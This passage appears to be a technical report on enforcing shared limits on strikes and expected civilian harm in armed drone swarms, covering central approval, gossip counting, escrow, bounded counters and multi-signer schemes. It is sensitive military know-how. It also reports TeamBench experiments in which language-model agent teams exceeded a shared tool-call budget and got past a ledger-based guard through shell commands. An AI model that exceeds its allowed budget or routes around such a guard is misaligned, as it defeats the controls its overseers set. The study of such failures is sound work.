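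SafeDiSTL keeps one budget for the whole team and divides the blame for a breach among the robots. The software first runs a complete attempt and records a cost whenever the worst breach so far gets worse. It then uses the simulator's equations to calculate how strongly each robot's action at that moment affected the result, and divides the cost in proportion. If three robots' influences are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, they receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the cost. During training, each robot's penalty depends on its own share. The software makes all penalties heavier when the team's average cost exceeds the budget, and lighter when it falls below.

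The table compares SafeDiSTL with a version that assigned equal blame to all robots. The researchers trained each version six times and tested it on 500 package runs for each number of obstacles.

| Obstacles | No breach: SafeDiSTL | No breach: equal blame | Delivered without a breach: SafeDiSTL | Delivered without a breach: equal blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 75.3% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
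| 2 | 55.4% | 73.3% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 70.8% | 3.5% | 0.6% |

SafeDiSTL therefore broke the rule in 18% of runs with one obstacle and in 83% with three. On the harder courses, teams with equal blame had fewer breaches but rarely delivered the package. With equal shares of 0.3, a swarm similarly keeps its limit by leaving most of its work undone.

In a second task, four robots had to stay in radio contact while they moved through narrow passages, and SafeDiSTL teams broke contact in 45% of runs. In the third task, which is closer to a density limit, six districts controlled the traffic entering a shared centre that was to hold at most about 8,786 vehicles. Compared with software trained without a limit, SafeDiSTL reduced the time above the limit by 99.7% and the number of completed trips by 29%.

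SafeDiSTL trains the team to keep its cost within the budget on average, but nothing stops the robots from exceeding the budget in a single run. The breach rates count even slight breaches, so they do not establish whether the teams met the budget on average. They still show that this training cannot replace a hard limit on strikes. The training could help planners work out which drones are best placed to leave a target to others, while fixed shares or a shared count serve as the actual limit.

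### Which limits divide

A limit can be divided among drones if each drone can stay within its share on its own. It can be divided by area if, for each patch of ground, a single drone or ground unit can keep the only valid count.

| Limit | Divisible? | Method and cost |
|---|---|---|
| No strike in a marked zone, or with an expected harm above 0.5 | By drone | Each drone checks its own strikes, and the swarm loses nothing |
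| At most 16 engagements | By drone | Shares add up to at most 16, but one drone may run out while others have engagements left |
| At most 6 in total expected harm, if the estimates add up to at least the true total | By drone, or at lower cost by group | Small shares rule out strikes that would fit within the total |
| At most 3 engagements in any circle of 500 m radius in any hour | By area | Each patch has its own count, with extra rules for circles that cross a boundary |
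| No more than the ordered number of hits on one vehicle | By area | Whoever controls the patch decides, but a moving vehicle can leave it |
| At least one of two power lines must survive, with either open to attack | Not divisible | One decision-maker controls both lines, or the commander gives up one target |
| Total harm when strikes make each other worse | Not divisible as it stands | Worst-case charges turn it into a sum, but block strikes that would do little harm alone |

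## Keeping one count for the whole swarm

Fixed shares leave part of the limit unused when targets appear in front of drones that have no share left. A swarm that can communicate avoids this by keeping a shared count during the mission. One authority can hold the count and approve each engagement, or the drones can pass a running total among themselves. Of the two, only central approval can guarantee a hard limit of 16 for twenty drones, because it requires drones to stop engaging targets when they lose contact.

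### Request, check, entry and approval

The authority can be a command post or one of the drones. It decides only whether a strike fits within the collective limits, not whether the target is lawful. Suppose the twenty-drone swarm has made 14 engagements with a total expected civilian harm of 5.2, and a drone finds a target with an expected harm of 0.4.

1. **Request.** The drone sends its tail number, a request number, the planned point of impact and the estimate of 0.4.
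2. **Check.** The authority adds the strike to its totals. The results, 15 engagements and 5.6 in expected harm, are within the limits of 16 and 6. It also checks the density limit.
3. **Entry.** The authority records the new totals, which reserves the engagement.
4. **Approval.** The authority sends its approval, and the drone may strike.

The check and the entry must form a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise the software could approve two simultaneous requests for the last remaining engagement. Heng proves that if check and entry are one step, and the authority confirms that everything each request relied on is still current, the result is the same as if the requests had come one at a time.

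That second condition matters because a drone's estimate can go out of date while it waits. In one of Heng's experiments, an AI agent handled phone customers' accounts, and a figure it had read changed before it acted. One version of the system checked only whether the action was allowed at that moment, and the agent acted on the old figure in all ten runs. No run went wrong in a version that also checked that the figure was still current. A swarm's authority should likewise reject a request if the harm estimate for that building has risen since the drone looked it up.

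Losing a message does not break the limit, as long as the entry comes before the approval:

| Lost message | Effect on the count | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Request | None | The drone waits and asks again |
| Approval | One engagement reserved but not made | The drone waits and asks again |
| Report of an abandoned attack | The reservation stands | The swarm has one engagement fewer |

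In each case the recorded total is either correct or too high. A drone that repeats a request must use the same request number, or the authority will count the strike twice.

### When the link to the authority fails

A drone that loses contact has only an old total. Suppose the limit is 16 and the drone's last total was 12. Since then, the other drones may have made four engagements or none. Heng proves that a checker with incomplete information can safely approve only what would be allowed in every situation that fits this information. In one of those situations the swarm has already reached 16, so the drone cannot safely strike. If its orders let it strike anyway, the limit is no longer guaranteed. It can keep striking safely only if the commander gave it a share of the limit in advance.

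Web companies face a milder form of this problem when they cap a customer's requests across many servers. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) describes making such a cap accurate, available and scalable at once as a fundamental challenge. Scale matters little for twenty drones, because even if each one makes an engagement every two minutes, the authority receives only ten requests a minute. But accuracy and availability still conflict. The same article cites engineers at the payments company Stripe, who consider these caps appropriate when users can slow down without affecting the outcome. A drone whose target is about to disappear into a tunnel may lose it by waiting.

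The harm to the mission depends on where the network breaks. If eight fully loaded drones stay in contact with the authority, they carry 16 munitions between them, enough to use the whole allowance if they find the targets. The other twelve can still observe but are not allowed to strike.

If the authority crashes, every drone must stop until a replacement takes over with a complete count. The authority can prepare by copying each entry to a backup and waiting for confirmation before it sends the approval. However, the backup cannot distinguish a crash from a broken link. If it takes over after 12 of 16 permitted engagements while the original authority is still working on the other side of a network split, each can approve four more, and the swarm ends at 20. The backup should therefore take over only when a person or a reliable signal has confirmed that the original has stopped approving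 strikes.

### The TeamBench experiment

Showing every drone the current count and letting it hold back near the limit may not be enough. Heng tested this approach with teams of AI agents on TeamBench, a benchmark that gives team members separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor ran commands and a verifier checked the result. All three used the language model gpt-6-sol at medium reasoning effort. The team shared a limit of 20 calls to the tool that runs commands.

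Heng compared three arrangements on a task built around this budget, with five runs of each:

| Arrangement | Runs that exceeded 20 calls | Calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72, median 70 |
| Team shown the current count | 4 of 5 | Median 29 |
| System refused the 21st call | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 in every run |

Displaying the count more than halved the typical number of calls, but most teams still went over budget. Refusing calls beyond the budget did not noticeably harm the work. Teams with an enforced budget had an average progress score of 0.874, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams.

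In an earlier round of 27 runs, the system's guard refused actions based on a count of entries in an internal ledger, but the teams were exceeding their limit through shell commands. The guard made no difference to how many runs passed, and the teams issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20. A swarm's authority could make a similar mistake if it counted only the strikes that drones request, and not those that an operator orders by hand.

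With so few runs, a result as lopsided as four failures against none would occur about 2% of the time even if displaying and refusing worked equally well. Zero failures in five runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The case for refusal rests instead on the program's design. A program that refuses every call after the twentieth keeps the limit, provided that every call passes through it and it counts correctly.

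The failure rate of the teams that were shown the count does not apply to drones with a fixed rule, which stop when their count reaches 16. A language model can read the count and continue anyway, so the experiment is more relevant to a swarm in which a language model chooses the strikes. Drones with fixed rules exceed the limit because their count is out of date. The experiment did not test this, since it involved no jamming and the displayed count was always current.

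### Gossip counting step by step

Without a central authority, drones can still estimate the swarm's total by gossip, which means repeatedly exchanging numbers with their neighbours. *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* (2011) describes a simple method called push-sum. Each drone holds two numbers, a sum and a weight. The sum starts as the drone's own count of engagements and the weight starts at 1. In each round, the drone:

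1. keeps half of its sum and half of its weight;
2. sends the other halves to a neighbour chosen at random;
3. adds any halves it receives to its own;
4. divides its sum by its weight to estimate the average per drone, and multiplies by the number of drones to estimate the total.

Suppose four squad leaders, A, B, C and D, use this method, and their squads have made 6, 4, 3 and 2 engagements, a total of 15. In the first round, A and C send to B, B sends to A, and D sends to C. B keeps 2 and receives 3 from A and 1.5 from C, so its sum is 6.5. Its weight is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. B's estimate of the total is 4 × 6.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 17.3.

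In the second round, A and D exchange halves, and so do B and C. In the third, A sends to B, B and D send to C, and C sends to A.

| Leader | Estimate at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| B | 16 | 17.3 | 14.4 | 15 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

The estimates soon approach 15, but they are inaccurate at first. After one round, D's estimate would allow eight more engagements, although the swarm has only one left.

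The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the swarm. *Optimal Gossip-Based Aggregate Computation* (2010) puts the minimum for any gossip method at a multiple of log n rounds for n participants. If each informed drone tells one other drone per round, the number of informed drones can at most double each round, so news from one drone needs at least five rounds to reach all twenty.

An accurate total takes longer. *Low complexity convergence rate bounds for the synchronous gossip subclass* (2023) gives a bound on the speed of push-sum when each of N participants sends a fraction q of its numbers in every round:

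(1 − q)² + q² × (1 − 1/N)

For twenty drones that can all reach each other and send half each time, this is about 0.49, so the squared error roughly halves in each round. A typical error of 10 engagements would fall below half an engagement after nine rounds, or 27 seconds at three seconds per round. The speed also depends on which neighbours the drones contact and how often, as *Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing* (2010) explains. A swarm strung out along a road, where each drone can reach only the next one, would take longer.

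Gossip methods can also follow a total that changes. In *Skywing*, Fox, Ponce and colleagues (2026) ran push-sum on eight networked programs arranged in a ring. Partway through, they replaced inputs between 90 and 100 with inputs between 110 and 115, and the estimates moved towards the new average.

*Meanshift Shape Formation Control Using Discrete Mass Distribution* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest example with robots. Twenty simulated robots used a related method to estimate how densely the whole swarm had gathered around given points, and their error fell to zero within 10 seconds. The method assumes that the network never splits. When robots leave the swarm, the others need a broadcast signal to reset their estimates. The researchers also tested ten real robots, but a single workstation simulated the exchanges between them, so the robots did not send their estimates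 to each other by radio.

### Lost messages and missing drones

Push-sum gives the right answer only if the swarm's total sum and total weight, including those in messages in transit, stay constant. Suppose a jammer blocks A's first message to B in the example. The message carried a sum of 3 and a weight of 0.5, so the remaining sums add up to 12 and the remaining weights to 3.5. All four leaders will eventually agree on a total of 4 × 12 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 13.7. Their agreement makes that total look reliable, but that total leaves room for two more engagements when there is really room for only one. A drone crash causes the same kind of error because the drone's sum and weight are lost.

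In the survey's remedy, a sender that detects a lost message adds the contents back to its own numbers. Jamming makes this risky because it can block the confirmation of a message that did arrive. The sender then adds back numbers that the receiver has also added, and the swarm counts them twice. *HARQ-based Quantized Average Consensus over Unreliable Directed Network Topologies* (2025) handles lost packets through feedback and retransmission. *A Linear Push-Pull Average Consensus Algorithm for Delay-Prone Networks* (2025) reaches the exact average despite delays, but only if the delays have an upper limit and the participants and links stay the same, conditions that an armed swarm under attack cannot rely on.

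For twenty drones, passing on a list of each drone's latest count is simpler than push-sum. A drone that receives a list compares it with its own and keeps the newer entry for each tail number. A lost message only delays an update, and a repeated message changes nothing. The messages are longer than in push-sum, but twenty small numbers are easy to send. The list also shows how old each entry is, which push-sum does not. The survey describes a similar method, in which each participant stores a limited number of the freshest entries.

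### How far an old total can overshoot

Even a gossip method that loses no messages delivers an old total. Suppose a swarm of twenty drones has made 15 of its 16 permitted engagements, every drone knows this, and each has one munition left. If news takes 30 seconds to spread and all twenty find targets within that time, each one's count shows room for one more engagement, so all of them strike. The swarm ends at 35 engagements, 19 over the limit, the same overshoot as if the drones had lost all contact after the fifteenth.

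The average case is much milder. If each drone makes one engagement every two minutes, the number that begin in 30 seconds is:

20 × 30 ÷ 120 = 5

About five more engagements would therefore begin after the sixteenth, before the report of it had reached every drone, bringing the total to about 21.

The average is a poor guide to the worst case because strikes cluster in time. When a column of vehicles drives into the search area, many drones find targets at once.

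### When a safety margin is enough

A safety margin makes the drones stop before their count reaches the limit. For a guarantee, the margin must cover every engagement that the other drones could have made without the news having arrived. Suppose news always arrives within a fixed time, and each drone can begin at most b engagements in that time. With n drones, a limit of L and a known count of k, a drone may strike only if:

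k + 1 + (n − 1) × b ≤ L

For five drones that each need at least 30 seconds between engagements, b is 1 and the margin is 4. Under a limit of 16, a drone may strike while its count is 11 or less. Even if the other four have each just made a strike that it hasn't counted yet, its own strike brings the total to at most 16.

For twenty drones the margin is 19, which is more than the limit, so no drone could strike at all. With a limit of 100, they could strike while their count was 80 or less. A guaranteed margin is therefore practical when the limit is large compared with the number of drones that could strike at once.

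The guarantee also depends on the 30-second condition, which a drone can enforce itself by striking only if every entry in its list is less than 30 seconds old. But then a single crashed drone stops the whole swarm from striking until the commander removes it from the list. To be safe, the commander would have to count all the crashed drone's remaining munitions as used.

A smaller margin may be acceptable for an average limit, or if the commander accepts a small chance of exceeding the limit. The figures below assume that engagements begin independently, at an average of five every 30 seconds.

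| Count at which drones stop | Average final total | Chance of exceeding 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 | 99% |
| 11 | 16 | 38% |
| 8 | 13 | 7% |
| 7 | 12 | 3% |

A margin of five, which matches the average delay, still fails in more than a third of missions. To bring the chance of failure below 5%, the drones must stop when their count reaches 7. Even then, if a column of vehicles appears when every drone's count is 6, all twenty may strike, bringing the total to 26.

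Heng also tried a margin on TeamBench, where the system refused any call that would leave fewer than 5 of the 20 allowed calls. This prevented agents from exceeding the limit but left some calls unused. Because the count on TeamBench was always current, refusing the 21st call gave the same protection and let agents use all 20.

During a network split, drones on one side receive no updates from the other, so a margin cannot be based on how late updates arrive. If the swarm splits into four groups before the first strike and each group stops at 7 engagements, the total can reach 28. A fixed share of 4 engagements per group would keep the total within 16.

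## Giving each drone a share in advance

A drone that already holds a share of the limit needs no message before it strikes, so jamming cannot push the swarm over the total. The share can be a munition on the drone's rack or an entry in its memory. An entry can move from one drone to another in flight, but it relies on software that may fail or be captured by an enemy.

### Loading no more than the limit allows

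The simplest way to enforce a limit of sixteen engagements is to send up only sixteen munitions. Every engagement uses at least one munition, so the swarm cannot make a seventeenth engagement, whatever its software does. In the twenty-drone example, the crew could put one munition on each of sixteen drones and use the other four as scouts or radio relays.

The crew has to count munitions over the whole period that the limit covers. If the limit is sixteen and ten go up in the first wave, only six may go up in the second, even if some of the first ten were on drones that crashed. The crew may replace a munition only after someone has recovered it unused.

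Loading sixteen munitions doesn't keep the swarm within its other limits. All sixteen could land on one street. Sixteen strikes at the per-drone threshold of 0.5 would also total 8, which exceeds the harm limit of 6. Twelve strikes would stay within that limit, as long as every drone obeys the threshold and the estimates are right.

The main drawback is that munitions cannot change drones in flight. If a target appears in front of a random drone, that drone has a 20% chance of being unarmed, and the target may be gone before an armed one arrives. Each armed drone that crashes also takes part of the allowance with it. If four armed drones crash before they strike, the swarm can make at most twelve engagements. Spare munitions on other drones would solve both problems, but then something other than the racks has to enforce the limit.

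### Setting a quantity aside

Database engineers solved a similar problem. Many customers may order from the same stock at once, and some orders take a long time to complete. Locking the stock record until each order finished would hold up everyone else. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) proposed setting aside the quantity an order might need and letting other orders draw on the rest.

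The database keeps the lowest and highest stock that could result, depending on which open orders go through. It approves a new order only if the stock would stay high enough even in the worst case. O'Neil gives an example that starts with 100 items, with the orders labeled A, B and C here.

| Event | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| A sets aside 50 | 50 | 100 |
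| B asks for 50 and requires that at least 20 remain | No change, because the stock could fall to 0 | No change |
| B sets aside 20 and requires that at least 30 remain | 30 | 100 |
| A asks for 20 more | No change, because the stock could fall to 10 | No change |
| C announces a return of 30 | 30 | 130 |
| A goes through | 30 | 80 |
| B falls through | 50 | 80 |
| C goes through | 80 | 80 |

C's return raises the lowest figure only once the return is complete. Similarly, an abandoned attack frees an engagement only once the drone confirms that it still carries the munition.

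O'Neil also lets an order set aside more than it will use, which he compares to an advance on travel expenses. A drone could do the same with expected civilian harm, setting aside 0.5 while it approaches a target and returning 0.2 if the harm map gives 0.3 for the final point of impact.

In this form, escrow still depends on one record for each quantity. A drone that cannot reach the record cannot set anything aside, so the method has the same weakness as central approval. To keep working under jamming, the swarm has to divide the record among its drones.

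### The Bounded Counter

In *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) divided the escrow record among data centres on different continents. Their Bounded Counter treats the difference between a count and its limit as a set of rights. Each data centre holds some of the rights and can use them without contacting the others. If it runs short, it can request a transfer from another centre.

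For a limit of 16 engagements there are 16 rights, or shares. Suppose that drones 1 to 16 start with one share each and drones 17 to 20 with none, and that all twenty carry two munitions. Each drone keeps a record of:

- the shares it held at launch;
- the shares it has given to each other drone;
- the shares it has used.

Only drone 3 may change drone 3's entries, although other drones keep copies of them. A drone calculates what it has left as:

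shares left = held at launch + received − given away − used

If drone 17 finds a target, it can ask drone 3 for its share. If drone 3 still has one, it records a gift of one share to drone 17 and sends its updated record. Drone 3 may not use the share after making that entry, and drone 17 may use it once the record arrives. The table shows four of the drones at that point, after drone 7 has made a strike.

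| Drone | Held at launch | Received | Given away | Used | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 17 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The limit holds even though the copies may be out of date. A drone always has the latest figures for what it has used and given away, because it made those entries itself. Its copy can only be missing shares that other drones have given it, so its count of what it has left may be too low but is never too high.

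Transfers cannot raise the total either, since every share that one drone receives is a share that another gave away. When the equation is added up over all the drones, the gifts cancel out:

total used = 16 − shares left − shares in transit

No drone can have fewer than zero shares left, so the total used cannot exceed 16.

Lost and repeated messages do no harm beyond delay. If jamming blocks the record on its way to drone 17, neither drone can use the share until drone 3 resends the record. If the record arrives twice, drone 17 keeps the larger figure for each entry, so it counts the gift only once. A repeated request could still lead drone 3 to give twice, so each request includes how many shares the asker has already received from that giver. The giver ignores the request if its own record shows a higher number.

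The swarm also has a limit on expected civilian harm, which needs its own shares. The commander could divide the allowance of 6 into 60 units of 0.1 and give five units to each of twelve drones. A strike with an expected harm of 0.5 would use one engagement and five units. The other four drones with an engagement share could strike only where no harm is expected, until another drone sends them some units.

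### How the counter performed in data centres

Balegas and colleagues tested their Bounded Counter on servers in the eastern United States, the western United States and Europe. In one test, many clients subtracted from a count that started at 6,000. With an ordinary counter, the clients together subtracted more than 6,000, even though each client checked that the count was above zero before subtracting. The excess grew with the number of clients. With the Bounded Counter, the total subtracted never exceeded 6,000.

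Most subtractions were fast because they used rights held locally. Delays occurred when a data centre had to fetch more rights, which happened more often as the supply ran low. A swarm with sixteen shares for twenty drones starts short of rights, so it would probably depend on transfers much more than the data centres did.

The researchers' rule for sharing out rights would also need to change. A data centre that runs low requests half the difference between its own rights and another centre's, and the other centre never transfers more than half of what it has. This works with thousands of rights, but a drone can't use half an engagement. A drone with a single share has to transfer all of it or none, so the swarm needs a rule for which drone's target comes first. A drone might transfer its share only if it has no target of its own in view.

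Shapiro and colleagues describe giving shares away before anyone needs them, as when one pharmacy donates part of its budget to another. A commander could likewise give a group of drones its share before the group flies behind a ridge.

### Shares during a network split

Suppose a jammer splits the swarm before its first strike, leaving twelve drones with 12 shares on one side and eight drones with 4 shares on the other. The smaller group finds five valid targets. Its drones can still pass shares to each other, so it can strike four of them, but it must leave the fifth alone even if the larger group finds nothing and keeps all 12 of its shares.

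The smaller group has to stop because it cannot find out what the larger one is doing. Under central approval, only the group with the authority could strike.

Any eight of these drones hold at least four shares, since only four drones in the swarm have none. If the jammer cut off eight drones at random, they would hold 6.4 shares on average, and the chance of their holding only four would be about 1.4%. But splits are seldom random, because they depend on hills and jammers. If the commander sends the four drones without shares to the same valley, the worst case becomes likely. Spreading those four out guards against this and has no drawback. With six shares, the smaller group could have struck all five targets.

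Zhu and Wang, who studied budgets shared by AI agents, prove that a group is guaranteed to be able to act during a split only if it holds shares that nobody else can use. As with fixed shares, this is because drones that cannot communicate cannot hold back for each other. If each of two drones is allowed to use the last unassigned engagement, both might use it. Having each drone toss a coin first makes this less likely but still possible, because both coins can come up in favour of striking. Assigning the engagement to one drone in advance prevents this, because the other must then refuse to strike.

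The proof does not specify how to distribute the shares. Zhu and Wang suggest matching them to expected demand, keeping a small reserve in several places, and moving shares before a known loss of contact. A wrong forecast will leave targets unstruck, but it cannot make the swarm exceed its limit.

### When a drone falls silent

Suppose the swarm has made 15 engagements and drone 5 has the last share. The command post authorises drone 5 to strike a vehicle, then loses contact with the drone. After two minutes the command post assumes it has crashed, takes back the share and gives it to drone 18, which strikes. But drone 5 had only flown behind a hill. It finds its vehicle and strikes too, bringing the total to 17, one over the limit.

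Waiting longer would not have solved the problem, because the command post still could not tell whether a silent drone had crashed before striking, had struck and could not report it, or was about to strike. Zhu and Wang show the same failure with payments. A worker sends a payment request and the reply is lost. The worker's controller returns the money to the budget, another worker spends it, and then the first payment goes through.

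Their remedy is to record what has happened to every unit of the budget. At all times:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

"Quarantined" is their word for units that may or may not have been used. In a swarm, these are unresolved strikes. Committed units have certainly been used, and forfeited units are written off. The last column of the table gives an invented example for 16 shares.

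| State | What it means for a share | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Available | A drone may use it or give it away | 7 |
| In transit | One drone has given it away and the other has not yet accepted it | 1 |
| Reserved | A drone has picked a target, but its software has not yet sent the release order | 1 |
| Unresolved | The release order may have gone out, and the outcome is unknown | 2 |
| Confirmed | A signed report shows that the drone made the engagement | 4 |
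| Written off | The commander has given up on finding out | 1 |
| Total issued | | 16 |

In this example the swarm has made at least four engagements and at most seven, because each unresolved or written-off share may have been used. It can make up to nine more with the shares that are available, in transit or reserved. Even if every uncertain engagement took place, the total could not exceed 7 + 9 = 16.

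A share passes through these states in a fixed order:

1. **Reservation.** The drone moves the share from available to reserved and saves the target and a request number in permanent memory.
2. **Unresolved strike.** Before it sends the release order, the drone marks the share as unresolved and saves that too.
3. **Confirmation.** A signed report of the release moves the share to confirmed. If there is proof that the release did not happen and no longer can, the share becomes available again.
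4. **Permanent write-off.** If no proof arrives, the commander may write the share off. Later evidence goes into the record, but the share never comes back.

If the drone's computer crashes between saving and releasing, saving first would at worst leave a share blocked although no strike took place, whereas releasing first could result in a strike that isn't counted against any share.

### Why a silent drone's share stays blocked

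In Zhu and Wang's system, every payment passes through a gateway, such as a payment service, that keeps its own record. If a worker stops responding, its controller can check with the gateway whether it accepted the request. The controller can also set a higher minimum order number, called a "fence", and the gateway then rejects every new request below it. If the gateway certifies that it never accepted the old request and that the fence is in place, the controller can safely return the money to the budget. The fence alone is not enough because it does not cancel a payment that the gateway has already accepted.

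Each drone carries its gateway on board, in the electronics that release the munition. Jamming that cuts off contact with the drone also cuts off contact with the gateway, the only device that could show whether the drone has struck. A fence cannot reach the gateway either, so the drone's share has to stay blocked until the drone reconnects or someone finds it.

A drone that received its share before launch can use it at any time without asking, so the command post must treat the share as possibly used from the drone's last report onwards, whether or not anyone had authorised a strike. Balegas and colleagues write that if a data centre fails permanently, the others can recover its rights, because every copy of the counter records which data centre holds them. Recovering a silent drone's share this way would require the commander to know that the drone will never strike again and that the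 copy of the counter includes its last strike, and the commander usually knows neither.

When a drone goes missing before it strikes, its share is lost too. If each of the sixteen drones with a share has a 25% chance of going missing this way, the swarm loses four engagements on average. The commander can hold some shares back at the command post and hand them out as drones disappear, but can't do so during long periods of jamming. A reserve therefore suits missions with many losses and good radio links. Early distribution is better when jamming is heavy.

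### What the tests of the budget method covered

Zhu and Wang checked their rules with software that explores every possible sequence of events in a small model. The main model, with two budget units and two participants, had 16,592 distinct states, none of which broke the rules. When they changed the rules to refund units after a timeout, the software found the double spending within a few steps.

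They also built a working version with two database programs and killed the programs nine times at awkward moments, such as after a payment had gone through but before the reply arrived. All ten test cases stayed within the budget. A separate checking program flagged the version that refunded after a timeout.

These tests make it unlikely that the basic procedure contains a simple error. They ran on one computer, without radios, drones or AI models, and the working version did not include transfers between separate stores. The proofs cover crashes, lost messages and network splits, but they assume that the gateway and the databases follow the protocol and that no spending can bypass them. A swarm's designers would have to show that these assumptions also hold for the release electronics, including any manual override.

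### Disarm timers and empty batteries

A commander cannot safely reissue a silent drone's share, even once a timer has disarmed the drone or its battery must be empty. The drone can no longer strike, but it may already have done so while it was silent. If it did, and the commander reissues its share, the swarm again ends at 17.

Zhu and Wang's certificate has to establish both that the drone did not use its share and that it no longer can. A disarm timer establishes only that it no longer can. Evidence that the share was not used could come from a recovery team that finds the wreck with its munition still attached, or from the drone if it reconnects. A drone that is still in contact can also disarm itself, report that its munition is unused and give its share away, but this is an ordinary transfer and doesn't need a timer.

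A timer is still useful for ending a mission. Suppose the commander writes off two silent drones' shares and wants to start a new mission with a limit of 16. Without a timer, one of those drones could strike during the new mission and bring that mission's total to 17. A timer lets the commander wait to start until both drones must have disarmed.

How long to wait depends on how accurate the clocks are. Suppose the timer is set for 60 minutes from launch and the drone's clock may run up to 1% slow. The timer could then last 60 ÷ 0.99, or about 60.6 minutes, so 61 minutes is long enough if the command post's clock is accurate. The two clocks don't need to show the same time of day, because both measure time since launch. A timer that relied on satellite time would be less safe, because an enemy could set it back by sending false signals.

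The timer hardware must keep running if the main computer restarts, and it must physically block the release even if the targeting software commands a strike. A munition already falling when the timer runs out counts towards the old mission because its engagement began before the deadline.

As evidence that a drone is no longer dangerous, an empty battery is weaker than a timer. The stated flight time is how long the drone can normally stay in the air, not how long it can remain dangerous. A drone that lands on a roof and turns off its motors may keep enough charge to remain dangerous for hours or days, and the munition's fuze may have its own battery.

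### Copied and captured drones

The Bounded Counter relies on each share having only one holder, but software is easy to copy. Suppose a technician prepares a replacement for drone 7 by copying its memory, and both aircraft end up in the air. Each uses its copy of drone 7's single share and reports that drone 7 has used one share. When the other drones merge these reports, they keep the larger figure, which is still one. The swarm therefore counts two engagements as one, and can make 17 while every record shows 16.

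Restoring a drone's memory from an old backup causes the same error, because the backup has no record of the strikes the drone has made since. A hardware counter that can only go up would reveal that the backup is old. To guard against copying, each drone needs an identity key that nobody can extract from its hardware, and the crew should issue new shares to a replacement drone instead of copying the old ones.

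A captured drone is harder to guard against because it has a genuine key. An enemy who controls its software could promise the same share to two drones, one on each side of a network split, and both promises would carry a valid signature. *Stingray* (Sridhar, Sonnino and Kokoris-Kogias, 2025) notes this weakness in payment systems that divide a budget among several computers, where a single malicious computer could approve any number of payments.

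Their solution requires several computers to approve each payment. With 3f + 1 computers, of which up to f may be malicious, a payment needs 2f + 1 signatures. Each computer may sign payments worth at most this fraction of the balance:

(f + 1) ÷ (2f + 1)

In the paper's example, four computers sign payments from an account with a balance of 9, and one of the computers may be malicious. Each payment of 1 needs three signatures, and each computer may sign six payments. The three honest computers can give 18 signatures between them. Every payment needs at least two of those, so the account can make at most nine payments, even if the malicious computer signs everything.

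If the malicious computer signs nothing, all three honest ones must sign each payment, and they run out after six. The account's owner then sends them a list of the six payments. They calculate that 3 units are left and sign two more payments. The last unit needs a separate transaction.

A swarm could use four drones or ground stations as signers in this way. With a limit of 16 engagements, each could sign for 10, which is two thirds of 16 rounded down. The swarm could then make at least 10 and at most 15 engagements before the signers had to compare records. But every strike would need three signatures, so a group of drones that could reach only two signers would have to stop striking. A swarm with more signers can tolerate more captured drones, but splits disrupt it more. With 19 drones as signers, it could tolerate six malicious ones, but each strike would need 13 signatures. If the swarm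 split into groups of 12 and eight, neither could strike.

Signatures also protect a swarm less than they protect a bank account. A payment has no effect until honest computers carry it out, but a captured drone can release every munition it carries without anyone's approval. To allow for two captured drones with two munitions each, the commander could issue 12 shares instead of 16 and turn off transfers. The honest drones could then make at most 12 engagements and the captured ones at most 4, which keeps the total within 16.

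### Robot swarms with tokens and blockchains

Researchers have used blockchains to protect swarms of small robots against faulty or malicious members. A blockchain is a shared record that every robot copies and extends by common rules, so no single robot can rewrite it. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design by Strobel and colleagues in which robots pay for the right to take part.

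The robots in both studies drive over a floor of black and white tiles and estimate what fraction is white. In Strobel's design, a robot has to deposit tokens to submit an estimate. It earns tokens if the estimate is close enough to the swarm's average and gets nothing otherwise, so a faulty robot eventually runs out of tokens and loses its influence.

Zakir and colleagues found two ways to defeat the rule that accepted estimates within 10 percentage points of the average. Anyone could read the rule, and malicious robots that reported 9 points below the average passed the test and lowered the result. The rule also failed when half of an eight-robot swarm was malicious from the start, because the average was then wrong and honest robots that joined later looked faulty.

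An alternative is to let the robots vote on which members to remove. About every eight minutes, each robot lists the members it suspects, using its own private criteria. The ledger removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. A newcomer may vote only after it has submitted a set number of valid estimates, which was either one or ten in the experiments.

The researchers simulated swarms that started with twelve robots and ran each setting ten times. In the hardest test, all twelve were honest at first, but malicious robots kept joining, and two more arrived for every robot the swarm removed. When newcomers could vote after submitting one estimate, malicious robots reached as much as 100% of the swarm, and the swarm did not recover. When newcomers had to submit ten estimates before voting, the malicious share peaked at 80% but fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when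 no more malicious robots joined. The swarms also expelled some honest robots by mistake. A trial with eight real robots, run once for each setting, showed a similar pattern.

A probation period like this could help a swarm that accepts new drones during a mission, but the rest of the method is poorly suited to strikes. Strobel's swarm can tolerate a few false estimates of floor colour while it works out which robots to remove, but wrong strikes cannot be undone. A captured drone could also behave perfectly until its first attack. Finally, Strobel's robots earn new tokens for good work, whereas a drone must never earn extra engagements, because that would raise the swarm's total.

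### Why a shared ledger stops during a split

Many ledgers add an entry only when enough members agree. If a ledger for twenty drones requires eleven to agree and the swarm splits into groups of twelve and eight, only the larger group can keep adding entries. If the swarm splits into two groups of ten, neither group can. Losing members can also stall a ledger. In Zakir and colleagues' simulations, the blockchain could stall after the swarm expelled too many honest robots, and it then stopped processing votes to remove the malicious ones.

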